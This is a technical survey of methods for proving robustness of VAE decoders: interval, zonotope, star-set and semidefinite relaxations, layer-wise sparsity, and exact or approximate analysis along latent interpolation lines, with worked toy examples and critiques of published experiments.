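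A quicker way is to replace the squares with linear upper bounds before propagating backwards. On the right half, (y₁ − 1)² ≤ 1 − y₁ and y₂² ≤ y₂, so the error is at most 1 − y₁ + y₂, which equals 1 because both outputs equal z. The left half works the same way, so a single cut is enough to prove the true maximum. For larger decoders, it also helps to combine the pixels into one expression before substituting, so that their dependence on the same latent coordinates can cancel.

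Splitting the latent box is very effective when it has few dimensions. Each split tightens the bounds on all the hidden values at once, so many ReLUs no longer need a relaxation. The competition's road-scene generators have five inputs, so splitting each input's range into ten parts gives 100,000 small boxes, which a GPU can handle by bounding many of them in parallel.

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of latent coordinates. On the MNIST decoder, intervals work at about a fiftieth of the radius that the semidefinite method reaches. Covering the larger box with boxes of the smaller size would take 50⁸, or about 39 trillion, if the latent vector has 8 coordinates, and about 10²⁷ if it has 16. Better bounds and selective cuts would greatly reduce these numbers, but for the radio decoder with 512 coordinates, halving each range once would give more than 10¹⁵⁴ boxes. Splitting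 ReLUs avoids this dependence on the latent dimension, but n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of states, and the MNIST decoder has around 10,000 hidden values.

### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope is a set of the form c + ε₁g₁ + … + εₘgₘ, where c is the centre, the vectors gᵢ are called generators, and each εᵢ varies independently between −1 and 1. A latent box is a zonotope with one generator per coordinate. A linear layer maps the centre and the generators exactly. For a ReLU whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the usual method encloses the graph between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and adds a generator for the gap between them. Zonotopes preserve the dependence between outputs that share an ε, which interval propagation discards. In the toy decoder, the parallel lines give y₁ the range [0, 1] and y₂ the range [−1.5, 1.5], and adding the squares of the two worst deviations from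 (0, 0) gives 3.25. Linear bounds with slopes of ½ give the same result because the parallel lines here also have slope ½. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates that, for a layer with d values and about d generators, memory grows with d² and the time for one linear map grows with d³.

A star set has a centre and generators like a zonotope, but its coefficients must satisfy a list of linear inequalities instead of varying independently. It can therefore represent the triangle relaxation exactly, by adding one coefficient for the ReLU's output and three inequalities for the sides of the triangle. In the toy decoder, the star set of possible outputs is the region with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the zonotope extends well beyond it. Finding each limit of a pixel's value requires solving a linear program, so star sets are slower than zonotopes. Star sets also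 allow an exact analysis, which splits the set in two at each undecided ReLU, one part for each state, and propagates both parts. The resulting union of star sets contains exactly the possible outputs, but the number of sets can double at every undecided ReLU.

### What current tools support

The four tools in the table took part in the 2026 competition. The entries follow the tool developers' descriptions, except for CORA's layers, which are inferred from the benchmarks it entered.

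| Tool | Main method | Layers and functions |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, built on auto_LiRPA | Linear bounds with branch and bound | Convolution, pooling, recurrent layers, transformers; ReLU, sigmoid, tanh |
| NNV | Star sets | Convolutional, recurrent and image segmentation networks |
| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting both inputs and neurons | Convolution; ReLU, sigmoid |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, splitting inputs or ReLUs | Convolution, recurrent layers, transformers; ReLU, sigmoid, softmax |

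All four tools entered the road-scene benchmark in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that CORA had not entered it a year earlier. A tool that enters a benchmark can read at least some of the benchmark's networks, but it may not be able to prove much about them.

Le and colleagues write that α-CROWN has no native support for transposed convolution, so they replace it with a layer that repeats each value and then applies an ordinary convolution. They prove that the replacement is a restricted kind of transposed convolution, and after retraining, image quality changed by at most 0.35 decibels. Their claim about missing support may be too strong for current tools. The road-scene generators enlarge five numbers into an image of at least 32 by 32 pixels, so the tools that handle them must support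 some form of upsampling.

In principle, no decoder needs to change for this reason, because a transposed convolution is the same as inserting zeros between the input values and applying an ordinary convolution. Le and colleagues use this identity in their proof. A native rule is more efficient, because writing out the full matrix of a large convolution would exhaust a graphics processor's memory.

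NNV's support for decoders has come slowly. In *Towards Generator Network Verification*, Stoebner (2021) had to leave the VAE unverified and fed its images to a classifier that NNV could analyse. Verifying transposed convolutions in an autoencoder was left to future work. The analysis was inconclusive for every image with zonotopes, but often gave an answer with star sets. This is weak evidence against zonotopes, because some of the input sets contained only a single image. A zonotope should be exact for such a set, so those failures probably came from the software or its settings.

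**Normalisation.** Batch normalisation is easy to bound because it is linear after training. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, is harder because it divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input. The α,β-CROWN team replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation in the vision transformers they contributed to the competition.

**Sigmoid and tanh.** When these functions come at the end of a decoder, the verifier can bound each pixel without approximating them. It computes linear bounds on the function's input and applies the function to both. Inside the network, or when several pixels enter one expression, it needs a line above the curve and a line below. Splitting the input range then makes the lines fit more closely, but it never makes the function exactly linear, as it does for a ReLU.

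**Attention.** Attention layers multiply values that both depend on the input. For a product xy with x ≥ lₓ and y ≥ l_y, multiplying out (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives the linear lower bound

xy ≥ l_y x + lₓ y − lₓ l_y,

and similar inequalities give the upper bounds. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound* (2024) extends splitting to such products and to division, and α,β-CROWN includes the method. The transformers in the competition's image classification benchmark are tiny, with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Support for attention in this sense is a long way from the large transformers that generate images today.

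**Other activations.** Le and colleagues also derived a new relaxation for the parametric ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope a instead of setting them to zero. Reusing the ordinary ReLU's rule would be unsound. With a = 0.25, for example, an input of −1 gives −0.25, but the rule allows a lower bound of 0. Writing the function as az + (1 − a)ReLU(z) gives the same upper and lower lines as their relaxation, and any tool that handles ReLUs and addition should accept it. For operations that can't be rewritten this way, auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* explains how users can supply their own bounding rule. The verifier's soundness then depends on that rule being correct.

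The competition's older specification format could not express nonlinear conditions, so contributors built them into the network as extra layers. A power-grid benchmark does this with quadratic and trigonometric functions. A decoder's squared error can be handled the same way, by adding final layers that subtract s, square and sum. The new version of the format, introduced in 2026, allows nonlinear operations directly. With either version, a tool based on linear bounds still has to replace each square with straight lines.

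## Semidefinite relaxation and the certified MNIST decoder

Semidefinite relaxation keeps the squares and products that linear methods must replace with straight lines. Dathathri and colleagues used it to certify their MNIST decoder, whose specification limits a squared error and is therefore already quadratic. The main drawback is that a proof for one digit can take hours, whereas interval bounds need a single pass through the decoder.

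### An exact description of the ReLU

Suppose h = ReLU(a), where a is a weighted sum of values in the previous layer plus a constant. Three inequalities describe this exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h(h − a) ≤ 0.

The first two inequalities make h and h − a non-negative, so the third can hold only if one of them is zero. This means h must be either 0 or a, whichever is larger. The triangle relaxation also allows every point between the bent line and the triangle's top edge. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) attributes the gap in linear relaxations to this difference. The rule that one of two quantities must be zero is naturally quadratic, and linear constraints on the values cannot express it.

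The method also needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on every value x in the network, which interval or linear propagation can supply. One more quadratic inequality expresses both limits:

(x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or equivalently x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

The problem has not yet been relaxed and is as hard as before. The goal is to maximize a quadratic function subject to quadratic constraints, a class of problems that includes NP-hard ones.

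### Certificates built from multipliers

To get a bound, write every constraint in the form cᵢ(x) ≤ 0, where x now stands for all the network's values together. Choose a number λᵢ ≥ 0, a multiplier, for each constraint, and define the Lagrangian

L(x, λ) = φ(x) − Σ λᵢcᵢ(x).

For any x that an input to the network can produce, every cᵢ(x) is at most zero, so L is at least φ. The maximum of L over all x, including values that no input can produce, is therefore an upper bound on the true maximum of φ. The multipliers only affect how tight the bound is.

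For the toy decoder with target (1, 0), the true maximum error is 1, but the interval and linear bounds are both 2. Expanding the squared error gives

(h₁ + h₂ − 1)² + (h₁ − h₂)² = 1 + 2(h₁² − h₁) + 2(h₂² − h₂).

Both hidden values lie between 0 and 1, which gives the constraints h₁² − h₁ ≤ 0 and h₂² − h₂ ≤ 0. With a multiplier of 2 on each of these constraints and 0 on all the others, the Lagrangian equals 1 everywhere. The error is therefore at most 1, and this bound is exact.

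The improvement comes from adding the two pixels' squared errors before bounding them. The product h₁h₂ appears in both with opposite signs and cancels, but a method that first bounds each pixel separately loses that cancellation. This certificate doesn't use the fact that at most one hidden value can be above zero.

The target (0, 0) does require that fact. The error is now 2h₁² + 2h₂², and the ranges of the hidden values only show that it is at most 4. The following identity proves the exact bound of 2:

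2 − 2h₁² − 2h₂² = 2(h₁ − h₁²) + 2(h₂ − h₂²) + 2h₁(z − h₁) + 2h₂(−z − h₂) + (1 − z²) + (h₁ + h₂ − 1)² + (h₁ − h₂ − z)².

The first five terms on the right are multipliers times constraints: two for the ranges of the hidden values, two for the ReLUs and one for the latent interval. None of these terms can be negative for a real behaviour of the decoder, and the last two terms are squares, so the left side cannot be negative either. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying it out.

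A semidefinite verifier automates this search by looking for multipliers and a bound that make the remainder, here the last two terms, a sum of squares. A quadratic polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when the symmetric matrix of its coefficients has no negative eigenvalue. Semidefinite programming is the branch of convex optimisation that handles this kind of condition.

### The matrix of products

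Another way to describe the relaxation starts with a vector v that contains the number 1 and all the network's values. The matrix vvᵀ contains the product of every pair of entries in v, so any quadratic expression in the values is linear in the entries of this matrix. The matrix has no negative eigenvalue, and it has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* (2023) derives the semidefinite program, which is convex, by dropping the rank requirement and keeping the eigenvalue condition.

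Without the rank requirement, the relaxation allows averages of real behaviours. In the toy decoder, the input z = 1 gives hidden values (1, 0), and z = −1 gives (0, 1). Averaging the two matrices of products gives a matrix with z = 0, both hidden values equal to ½, z² = 1 and h₁h₂ = 0. No input produces these values, since z = 0 makes both hidden values zero. Such averages do not loosen the bound, because the average of several errors is never larger than the largest of them. The relaxation gap comes from matrices that satisfy all the constraints but are not averages of real behaviours.

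However, the averages make the solution hard to interpret. The values in the optimal matrix need not correspond to any input, so they may not reveal the worst latent vector. A verifier still needs an attack to find a counterexample.

### A valid bound from any multipliers

General-purpose semidefinite solvers usually use interior-point methods, which need memory proportional to n⁴ and time proportional to n⁶ for a network with n values. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that 10,000 values would need about 10 petabytes of memory. Their solver, SDP-FO, is a first-order method, so it uses only gradients. It searches over the multipliers alone, in a form where any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound.

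To derive this form, first rescale every value so that its limits are −1 and 1. The Lagrangian is quadratic, so one can write it as

L(x, λ) = c + gᵀx + ½xᵀHx = c + ½vᵀMv.

The number c, the vector g and the matrix H depend on the multipliers λ. M has a zero in its top left corner, g along the rest of its first row and column, and H in the remaining block.

Next, choose a number κᵢ ≥ 0 for each entry of v. Let diag(κ) be the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M. If μ is negative, add −μ to every κᵢ. This raises all the eigenvalues by the same amount, so none is negative any more. It follows that

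½vᵀMv ≤ ½ Σ κᵢvᵢ² ≤ ½ Σ κᵢ,

where the last step holds because every entry of v lies between −1 and 1. The bound on φ is therefore c plus half the sum of the corrected κᵢ. Nothing in this argument requires λ or κ to be optimal.

The toy decoder with target (1, 0) shows the effect of different choices of λ. After rescaling, its error is half the sum of the squares of the two hidden values. If every λ is zero, then c is zero and M is diagonal, with entries 0, 0, 1 and 1 for the constant, z, h₁ and h₂.

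| κ for the constant, z, h₁, h₂ | Smallest eigenvalue | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, ½, ½ | −½ | 1.5 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 2 |

All four bounds are valid, and the third is exact. The earlier certificate reaches the same value differently, with multipliers that make M zero and c equal to 1, so every κ can be zero. Some optimal solution always has κ equal to zero for all entries except the constant. The other entries are still useful in practice because they smooth the early part of the search.

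The correction for a negative eigenvalue applies to every entry of v, so it grows with the size of the network. With 10,000 entries, a smallest eigenvalue of −0.001 adds about 5 to the bound, which is about an eighth of the decoder's threshold of 40.97. The search therefore has to bring the negative eigenvalues very close to zero.

### How SDP-FO searches

The solver works as follows:

1. Bound propagation computes limits on every value in the network. For the decoder, Dathathri and colleagues used intervals.
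2. The search starts with every λ at zero and a simple choice of κ.
3. The Lanczos algorithm estimates the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M and the corresponding eigenvector.
4. Automatic differentiation, with the eigenvector held fixed, gives the direction in which the bound falls fastest. A standard optimiser takes a step in that direction.
5. Any multiplier that has become negative goes back to zero. The solver then returns to step 3, keeping the lowest bound found so far.

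The memory savings come mainly from step 3. Lanczos only needs the products of the matrix M with a sequence of vectors. The vector g is the gradient of the Lagrangian at x = 0, and the product of H with a vector is the derivative of a gradient. Computing these takes a small, fixed number of forward and backward passes through the network, as in ordinary training. The solver never stores M, so its memory use grows linearly with the number of values.

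A quadratic specification adds no difficulty, because φ simply contributes its own entries to g and H.

Lanczos is fast, but using it for the final bound could make that bound invalid. It estimates the smallest eigenvalue from the best vector it has found, so apart from rounding error, the estimate can be too high but not too low. An overestimate makes the bound too low, and the verifier could then certify a false property. Dathathri and colleagues therefore compute every reported bound with an exact eigendecomposition, a standard routine that finds all the eigenvalues without this kind of approximation.

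For one image classifier, the exact bound differed from the Lanczos estimate by 0.14 on average, enough to change the verdict in a close case. The exact routine took about 5 minutes for that classifier and 2 hours for the decoder. A Lanczos run on the decoder took about 0.2 seconds, so the search can run it thousands of times.

The certificate consists of λ and κ. Another program can check it by rebuilding the matrix and computing its smallest eigenvalue, without repeating the search. The proof also depends on the limits from step 1, so the program must either take them as given or recompute them.

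### The decoder experiment

Dathathri and colleagues trained a VAE on MNIST with standard training and tested its convolutional decoder on 100 digits at a range of radii α. A gradient attack gave an upper bound on the share of robust digits, and interval propagation was the baseline.

Intervals certified half of the digits at a radius of about 0.01, and SDP-FO certified half at about 0.5. The paper's introduction says the proved bounds closely match the attack "across a wide range of inputs", but the caption of the results figure limits the close match to radii of up to 0.1.

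These statements are compatible, but the result at 0.5 is weaker than one might expect from the introduction. Up to a radius of 0.1, the attack and the proof together nearly determine the share of digits that are robust. At larger radii, SDP-FO still certifies many digits but leaves others undecided. The sample also has only 100 digits, so a share of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

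Each proof took less than 7 hours on one P100, a graphics processor from 2016. At 7 hours per proof, testing 100 digits at a single radius would take about 29 days on one processor. But each run gives an upper bound on the error, so testing a different error threshold doesn't require a new run.

The fiftyfold improvement is impressive, but it is relative to the weakest of the standard methods. The experiment did not include a linear method, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement requires semidefinite relaxation.

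SDP-FO may have had room to improve, however, because it started from the same loose interval bounds that performed so badly on their own. Loose bounds hurt it less partly because its quadratic ReLU constraint doesn't include them, whereas the triangle relaxation becomes looser as the input range widens. The bounds still matter because they limit how large the squared terms in the matrix can become. On a small MNIST classifier, replacing interval bounds with CROWN's linear bounds raised the certified share from 83.0% to 91.2%, close to the attack's upper limit of 93.4%. The same change might well have helped the decoder.

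The decoder's size is slightly uncertain because the paper's stated total of about 10,000 values does not match its list of layers. The list has a fully connected layer of 1,568 values, a transposed convolution with 32 channels that doubles the grid, and another that keeps the grid's size. These layers produce a 28 by 28 image only if the first one forms a 14 by 14 grid with eight channels, and the middle layer alone then has 25,088 values. If the list contains a misprint and the last layer also doubles the grid, the three layers have 8,624 values, which is much closer to the stated total.

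The running times, however, suggest a larger decoder. The exact eigendecomposition took 24 times as long for the decoder as for a classifier with roughly 10,000 values. Running time grows with the cube of the matrix size, so a decoder with about 27,000 values would take about 20 times as long. The proofs are equally valid at either size, but the larger figure would mean that the method had handled a considerably larger network than the paper states.

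### Looser bounds on larger networks

In 2020, the same solver also outperformed a linear relaxation on a classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It proved the classifier robust on 40% of images, compared with 6% for the linear relaxation. Like the MNIST classifier described earlier, this one was not trained to be easier to verify.

The bounds became looser as the networks grew. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 10,000 values, SDP-FO certified 39.6% of the images, and the attack's upper limit was 53.0%. On one with about 20,000 values, it certified 32.8% against a limit of 64.0%. The gap, which is the share of images left undecided, grew from 13 to 31 percentage points. Dathathri and colleagues report that the gap widened further in preliminary tests on larger networks. They conclude that further scaling needs a better relaxation or a better way of solving it.

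For small networks, the relaxation seems to be the main problem. On ten examples from a classifier with about 1,000 values, SDP-FO's bound was on average only 0.10 worse than that of a commercial interior-point solver, which finds the relaxation's optimum almost exactly. That optimum was 0.80 above the value the attack reached. The interior-point solver cannot run on the larger networks, so it is unclear whether the relaxation is also the main problem there.

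### Splitting the matrix by layers

Later work has tried to avoid handling the whole network in one large matrix. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) starts from DeepSDP, a semidefinite verifier by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas. DeepSDP also covers activation functions other than ReLU. For example, the straight line between any two points on a sigmoid or tanh curve has a slope between 0 and 1, which is a quadratic constraint.

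Most constraints involve only one layer and the next, so the entries of the large matrix that link more distant layers are mostly zero. Xue and colleagues prove that treating a few of these zeros as nonzero makes the pattern of nonzero entries chordal, meaning that every loop of four or more connected values has a shortcut between two values that are not neighbours on the loop. A known theorem then shows that the large matrix satisfies its eigenvalue condition exactly when it can be split into smaller matrices that satisfy theirs, so the split loses no accuracy. Each smaller matrix covers two adjacent layers, together with the last layer and the constant.

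Xue and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts the motion of a cart balancing a pole. Applying the network repeatedly gives a long trajectory, and each time step adds four hidden layers of 40 values. The original DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory after three steps, on a machine with 692 gigabytes. A version that splits the matrices a second time handled 30 steps, or 120 hidden layers. They have not proved that the second split preserves accuracy, but they observed no loss.

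Splitting the matrix would save very little for the MNIST decoder, which is shallow and wide. Any group must contain at least two adjacent layers, and the decoder's first two layers hold more than 90% of its values on either reading of its size. The technique suits deep, narrow networks, and a decoder that produces long trajectories step by step would benefit much more.

### When the relaxation is exact

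A semidefinite relaxation is tight if its optimum equals the true maximum. One way to prove tightness is to show that some optimal matrix has rank one, because such a matrix corresponds to a real behaviour of the network. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this approach for DeepSDP. It proves tightness for a single neuron and for one layer whose inputs fill an ellipsoid. For a box of inputs, the result requires a diagonal weight matrix, so each input feeds only one neuron.

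The decoder specification falls outside all of these cases because its inputs form a box, every latent coordinate can affect every value in the first layer, and the decoder has several layers. The relaxation may still be tight for decoders, but one has to measure the gap by experiment.

A larger relaxation can close gaps that the basic one leaves. Each level of the sum-of-squares hierarchy adds products of more values, and the second level includes products of up to four. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) studies when that level is exact, again for one-layer networks. The computation grows steeply, because without sparsity the second level needs a matrix with a row for each pair of values, or about 50 million rows for 10,000 values.

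### Semidefinite bounds inside linear propagation

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps linear bound propagation and uses a semidefinite relaxation only to improve the constants in its linear bounds. The method is for inputs in a ball, where the total Euclidean change is limited. Standard linear propagation first encloses the ball in a box, whose corners lie far outside the ball.

A small example shows the improvement. Suppose x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. On the square around this disk, the best standard upper bound is

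ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1.

Each ReLU outputs half the sum of its input and the input's absolute value. On the disk, |x₁| + |x₂| is at most √2, so the constant can fall from 1 to about 0.71. With n inputs, the constant can shrink by a factor of up to √n. The method adds only one parameter per layer, whereas the number of parameters in a full semidefinite relaxation grows with the square of the layer's width.

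On a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of 200 images, taking an average of 73 seconds each. α-CROWN certified 2.5%, and an attack showed that at most 72.5% could be certified. A full semidefinite relaxation is still much tighter when it fits in memory. On a small MNIST network, it certified 53%, compared with 32.5% for SDP-CROWN and an upper limit of 54%. Chiu and colleagues say full semidefinite solvers are practical only up to about 10,000 neurons. Their SDP-CROWN results come from networks they retrained to have small Lipschitz constants, so they don't show how the method would perform on an ordinarily trained decoder.

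The decoder specification uses a latent box, for which SDP-CROWN is less useful. A ball, measured in the encoder's standard deviations, would arguably suit a normal distribution better. With eight latent coordinates, a ball of radius 3.9 contains 95% of the encoder's samples. A box with the same probability extends 2.7 standard deviations on either side of the centre in each coordinate, and its corners are 7.7 standard deviations from the centre. A proof for the box has to cover these corners, although the encoder almost never produces samples there. Even with a ball, SDP-CROWN would still need linear upper bounds on the squared error.

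### Later bounds on decoders

As of late 2026, no published work appears to have repeated the 2020 test on another decoder while keeping the squared error, the box scaled by the encoder's standard deviations, and ordinary training. Research on semidefinite verification still mostly concerns classifiers. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026), for instance, targets datasets with many classes.

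The closest later work changes either how the model is trained or which property is verified. Xu and colleagues bound a decoder's worst error over a latent box, but they use intervals and train the VAE to keep those intervals small. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2021) limits the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder during training.

*diffGHOST* (2026), which generates synthetic movement trajectories, uses a Lipschitz constant L to bound how far a VAE decoder's output can vary over a latent box. If the box's diagonal has length d, no output is farther than Ld/2 from the output at the box's centre. The bound doesn't compare the output with an original trajectory. The paper's proof combines the Lipschitz constants of the separate layers. Multiplying such constants is fast, but the result is often far too large, because the inputs that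 one layer stretches most are rarely those the next layer stretches most.

Jordan and Dimakis get much tighter constants by using zonotopes to bound the decoder's derivatives over the box. For their convolutional MNIST VAE, this took 1.4 seconds per box and gave an average constant of 875 at a latent radius of 0.05. That radius would equal α = 0.5 for an encoder with standard deviations of 0.1.

Their constants are still too large for the reconstruction specification. A constant of 875 allows the pixels to change by up to 44 in total. No pixel can change by more than 1, so the squared drift is also at most 44, but this bound exceeds the threshold of 40.97. For their smallest VAE the bound is 34, so a proof by the triangle inequality would succeed only if the decoder's squared reconstruction error at the centre of the box were about 0.3 or less. A VAE with a short latent vector normally has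 a much larger error on digits.

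## Certifying every output along a line between two latent vectors

Existing proofs over latent boxes cover every direction around the latent vector of one image, but only for short distances. A line between the latent vectors of two images covers a single direction over a much longer distance. Decoding points along such a line is a common way to change one image gradually into another, such as a face turned left into the same face turned right. Because a line has only one dimension, a verifier can follow the decoder's output along it exactly, or almost exactly, even in fairly large networks.

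### Why convex relaxations fail on interpolations

Let e₁ and e₂ be the latent vectors of the two images. The points between them are e₁ + t(e₂ − e₁), with t running from 0 to 1, and the decoder usually maps this segment to a crooked path in image space. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, point out that any convex set containing the two end images also contains their pixel-wise average. For a head turned left and the same head turned right, that average is a double exposure with two noses. Interval, zonotope, linear and semidefinite relaxations all enclose the outputs in a convex set, so even the tightest of them includes this average, which a good decoder never produces between the two images.

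The toy decoder with outputs y₁ = |z| and y₂ = z gives (1, −1) at z = −1 and (1, 1) at z = 1. Any convex relaxation that contains both outputs also contains their average, (1, 0), which no z produces. Suppose a second network, a detector, computes the score |y₂| − y₁ + ½ and reports an attribute if the score is positive. The score is ½ on every real output, because |y₂| equals y₁, but it is −½ at (1, 0). Therefore, no convex relaxation of the decoder's outputs can prove that the detector always reports the attribute.

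This argument matters only for conditions that can fail at an average of acceptable images, such as a requirement on a detector's output. It does not affect a bound on squared reconstruction error, because that error is convex and its value at an average never exceeds its largest value at the images being averaged. The argument also assumes that one convex set has to cover the whole line. If we cut the toy decoder's interval at z = 0, the outputs on each half form a straight segment, which is convex, and the proof succeeds.

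### Following a segment exactly

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, choose such cuts so that the analysis loses nothing. Their method, ExactLine, applies to piecewise-linear networks, which include those built from convolutions, fully connected layers, batch normalisation and ReLUs. It works as follows:

1. Represent the line by its two endpoints.
2. At a linear layer, apply the layer to the endpoints. A linear map always turns a straight segment into another straight segment (or a single point).
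3. At a ReLU layer, look for coordinates that have opposite signs at the two ends. If a coordinate goes from a to b, it crosses zero at the fraction a/(a − b) of the way along. Cut the segment there, then apply the ReLU to all the endpoints, old and new.
4. Pass each piece to the next layer and repeat.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a tiny network that computes a loan-approval score and a premium from a person's age and income. The person is 20, earns $30,000 a year, and expects their income to rise steadily to $50,000 at 30. Along this line, the score before the ReLU goes from −1 to 2 and the premium from 4 to −2. They cross zero one third and two thirds of the way along, which splits the line into three pieces. After the ReLU, the (score, premium) pairs at the four endpoints of these pieces are (0, 4), (0, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the path between neighbouring endpoints is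 straight. The approval score therefore stays at zero until the person is about 23 years and four months old.

Once the pieces are known, many specifications are easy to check. A convex condition holds on a whole piece if it holds at both ends. The largest squared error is at an endpoint of some piece, so the quadratic maximisation that makes latent boxes difficult reduces to comparing the errors at the endpoints. In the toy decoder, the endpoints are (1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each has a squared distance of 1 from the target (1, 0), so the exact maximum is 1, half the value given by interval and linear bounds.

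The amount of computation depends on the number of pieces. A layer of d ReLUs can cut each piece at most d times, so with l such layers the number of pieces grows at most like dˡ. This bound is polynomial in d for a fixed number of layers but exponential in depth. For example, the function 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½) folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to its original length. Applying it 20 times gives about a million pieces with only 40 ReLUs.

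Ordinary classifiers divide a line into far fewer linear pieces than the worst case because most of their ReLUs never switch along it. On lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 photographs, Sotoudeh and Thakur found an average of 2,583 pieces for the smallest of three classifiers and 14,065 for the largest. The method often took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

Mirman and colleagues argue that decoders are harder to verify, and that better decoders produce more linear pieces. A decoder that only fades one picture into another needs no bends, but one that turns a head needs them because pixels must brighten and darken at different points along the line. They suggest treating the number of pieces as the model's "generative resolution".

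Memory tends to run out before time does, since each endpoint requires storing a value for every neuron in the current layer. The widest layer of the face decoder appears to have 16 channels of 64 by 64 values, or 65,536 in all. At four bytes per value, a graphics processor with 12 gigabytes of memory can hold at most about 46,000 endpoints at that layer, even if it stores nothing else.

### Replacing short pieces with boxes

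ApproxLine, the method of Mirman and colleagues, saves memory by giving up some exactness. It represents the possible values at each layer as a collection of segments and boxes. It propagates the segments as ExactLine does and uses interval arithmetic for the boxes. Before each convolutional layer, it finds long chains of segments, puts boxes around short neighbouring ones and merges those boxes. The method is the same as ExactLine if it skips this step every time, and the same as ordinary interval propagation if it boxes the original line at the start.

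*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) is the final version of this work and calls the method GenProve. Like ApproxLine, GenProve gives both deterministic and probabilistic guarantees. The example and experimental figures below come from the 2020 version.

For a probabilistic guarantee, each piece also has a weight equal to the fraction of the original latent line that maps to it. This weight is different from the piece's length in image space, because the image may change quickly along one part of the line and hardly at all along another. When a ReLU splits a piece, each part gets a share of the piece's weight proportional to the part's length. When several pieces are merged into a box, the box's weight is the sum of their weights.

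The 2020 paper works through an example with two-dimensional "images". The decoder has turned the latent line into a chain of four segments through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2), with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. A small classifier then applies a ReLU to both coordinates. The first coordinate changes sign halfway along the first and third segments, so each of these splits in two:

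| Piece after the ReLU | Weight |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) to (0, 2.5) | 0.1 |
| (0, 2.5) to (0, 3) | 0.1 |
| (0, 3) to (0, 3.5) | 0.2 |
| (0, 3.5) to (0, 4) | 0.1 |
| (0, 4) to (1, 4.5) | 0.1 |
| (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2) | 0.4 |

The first five pieces are close together. ApproxLine replaces them with a box in which the first coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and the second from 2 to 4.5, with a weight of 0.6. It now stores four points instead of seven, two for the box and two for the remaining segment.

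The classifier's linear last layer turns the box and the segment into ranges of scores for two classes. The first class scores higher everywhere in the box, but the segment contains a point where the first class scores 2.75 and the second scores 3. Counting only the regions where the first class always scores higher gives a lower bound of 0.6 on the probability that a random point on the latent line is assigned to that class.

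For an upper bound, the method counts every region in which the first class has the higher score at one or more points. The segment starts at (1, 4.5), which is a corner of the box, so the first class has the higher score there and the upper bound is 1. The bound can be tightened by finding the point where the two scores are equal, which is easy because their difference changes linearly along the segment. If that point were a quarter of the way along, the probability would be exactly 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

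With this refinement, segments contribute no uncertainty, and the gap between the two bounds is the total weight of the boxes whose scores cross the decision boundary. A loose box doesn't widen this gap if its scores are far from the boundary, so the method can be very precise even after discarding much of the detail.

The deterministic version leaves out the weights and proves a property only if it holds on every segment and in every box.

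### The experiments on faces

Mirman and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young". Their decoder has 74,128 neurons and produces 64-by-64-pixel images from 32 or 64 latent coordinates. A second network with 24,676 neurons, the attribute detector, outputs one score per attribute, and a positive score counts as a detection. The decoder has no sigmoid at the end, so the two networks together are piecewise linear.

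They measure what they call attribute consistency, the probability that the detector classifies attribute i the same way in the decoded image of a random point between latent vectors e₁ and e₂ as in the decoded image of e₁. They averaged it over the 40 attributes and 100 pairs of photographs whose labels all matched. Each method had 60 seconds per problem, and a method that ran out of time or memory got the uninformative bounds 0 and 1.

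ApproxLine took less than 30 seconds, and its bounds were on average less than 0.002 apart. The exact method often ran out of memory. A hybrid zonotope method was the fastest but proved nothing. Two more precise zonotope methods needed too much memory for the face networks, so they were tested on a smaller model of MNIST digits, where they also proved nothing. The exact method succeeded on that model but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. The paper's main text says the MNIST decoder has 74,128 neurons, while the appendix says 14,512. The appendix is probably right, since its figure matches the list of layers.

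The failure of the zonotope methods is consistent with the non-convexity argument, but these methods had to cover each line with a single set. The experiments did not test a zonotope or linear verifier that first cuts each line into a thousand short pieces, which takes little compute and might have given much better results.

The comparison also set a demanding target for random sampling, which had to produce a 99.99% confidence interval no wider than 0.002 and often ran out of time. By the usual normal approximation, this takes about 700,000 samples if the true probability is 0.95, while an interval ten times as wide takes about 7,000. ApproxLine's advantage is therefore largest when someone needs very tight bounds or certainty that a property holds at every point of the line.

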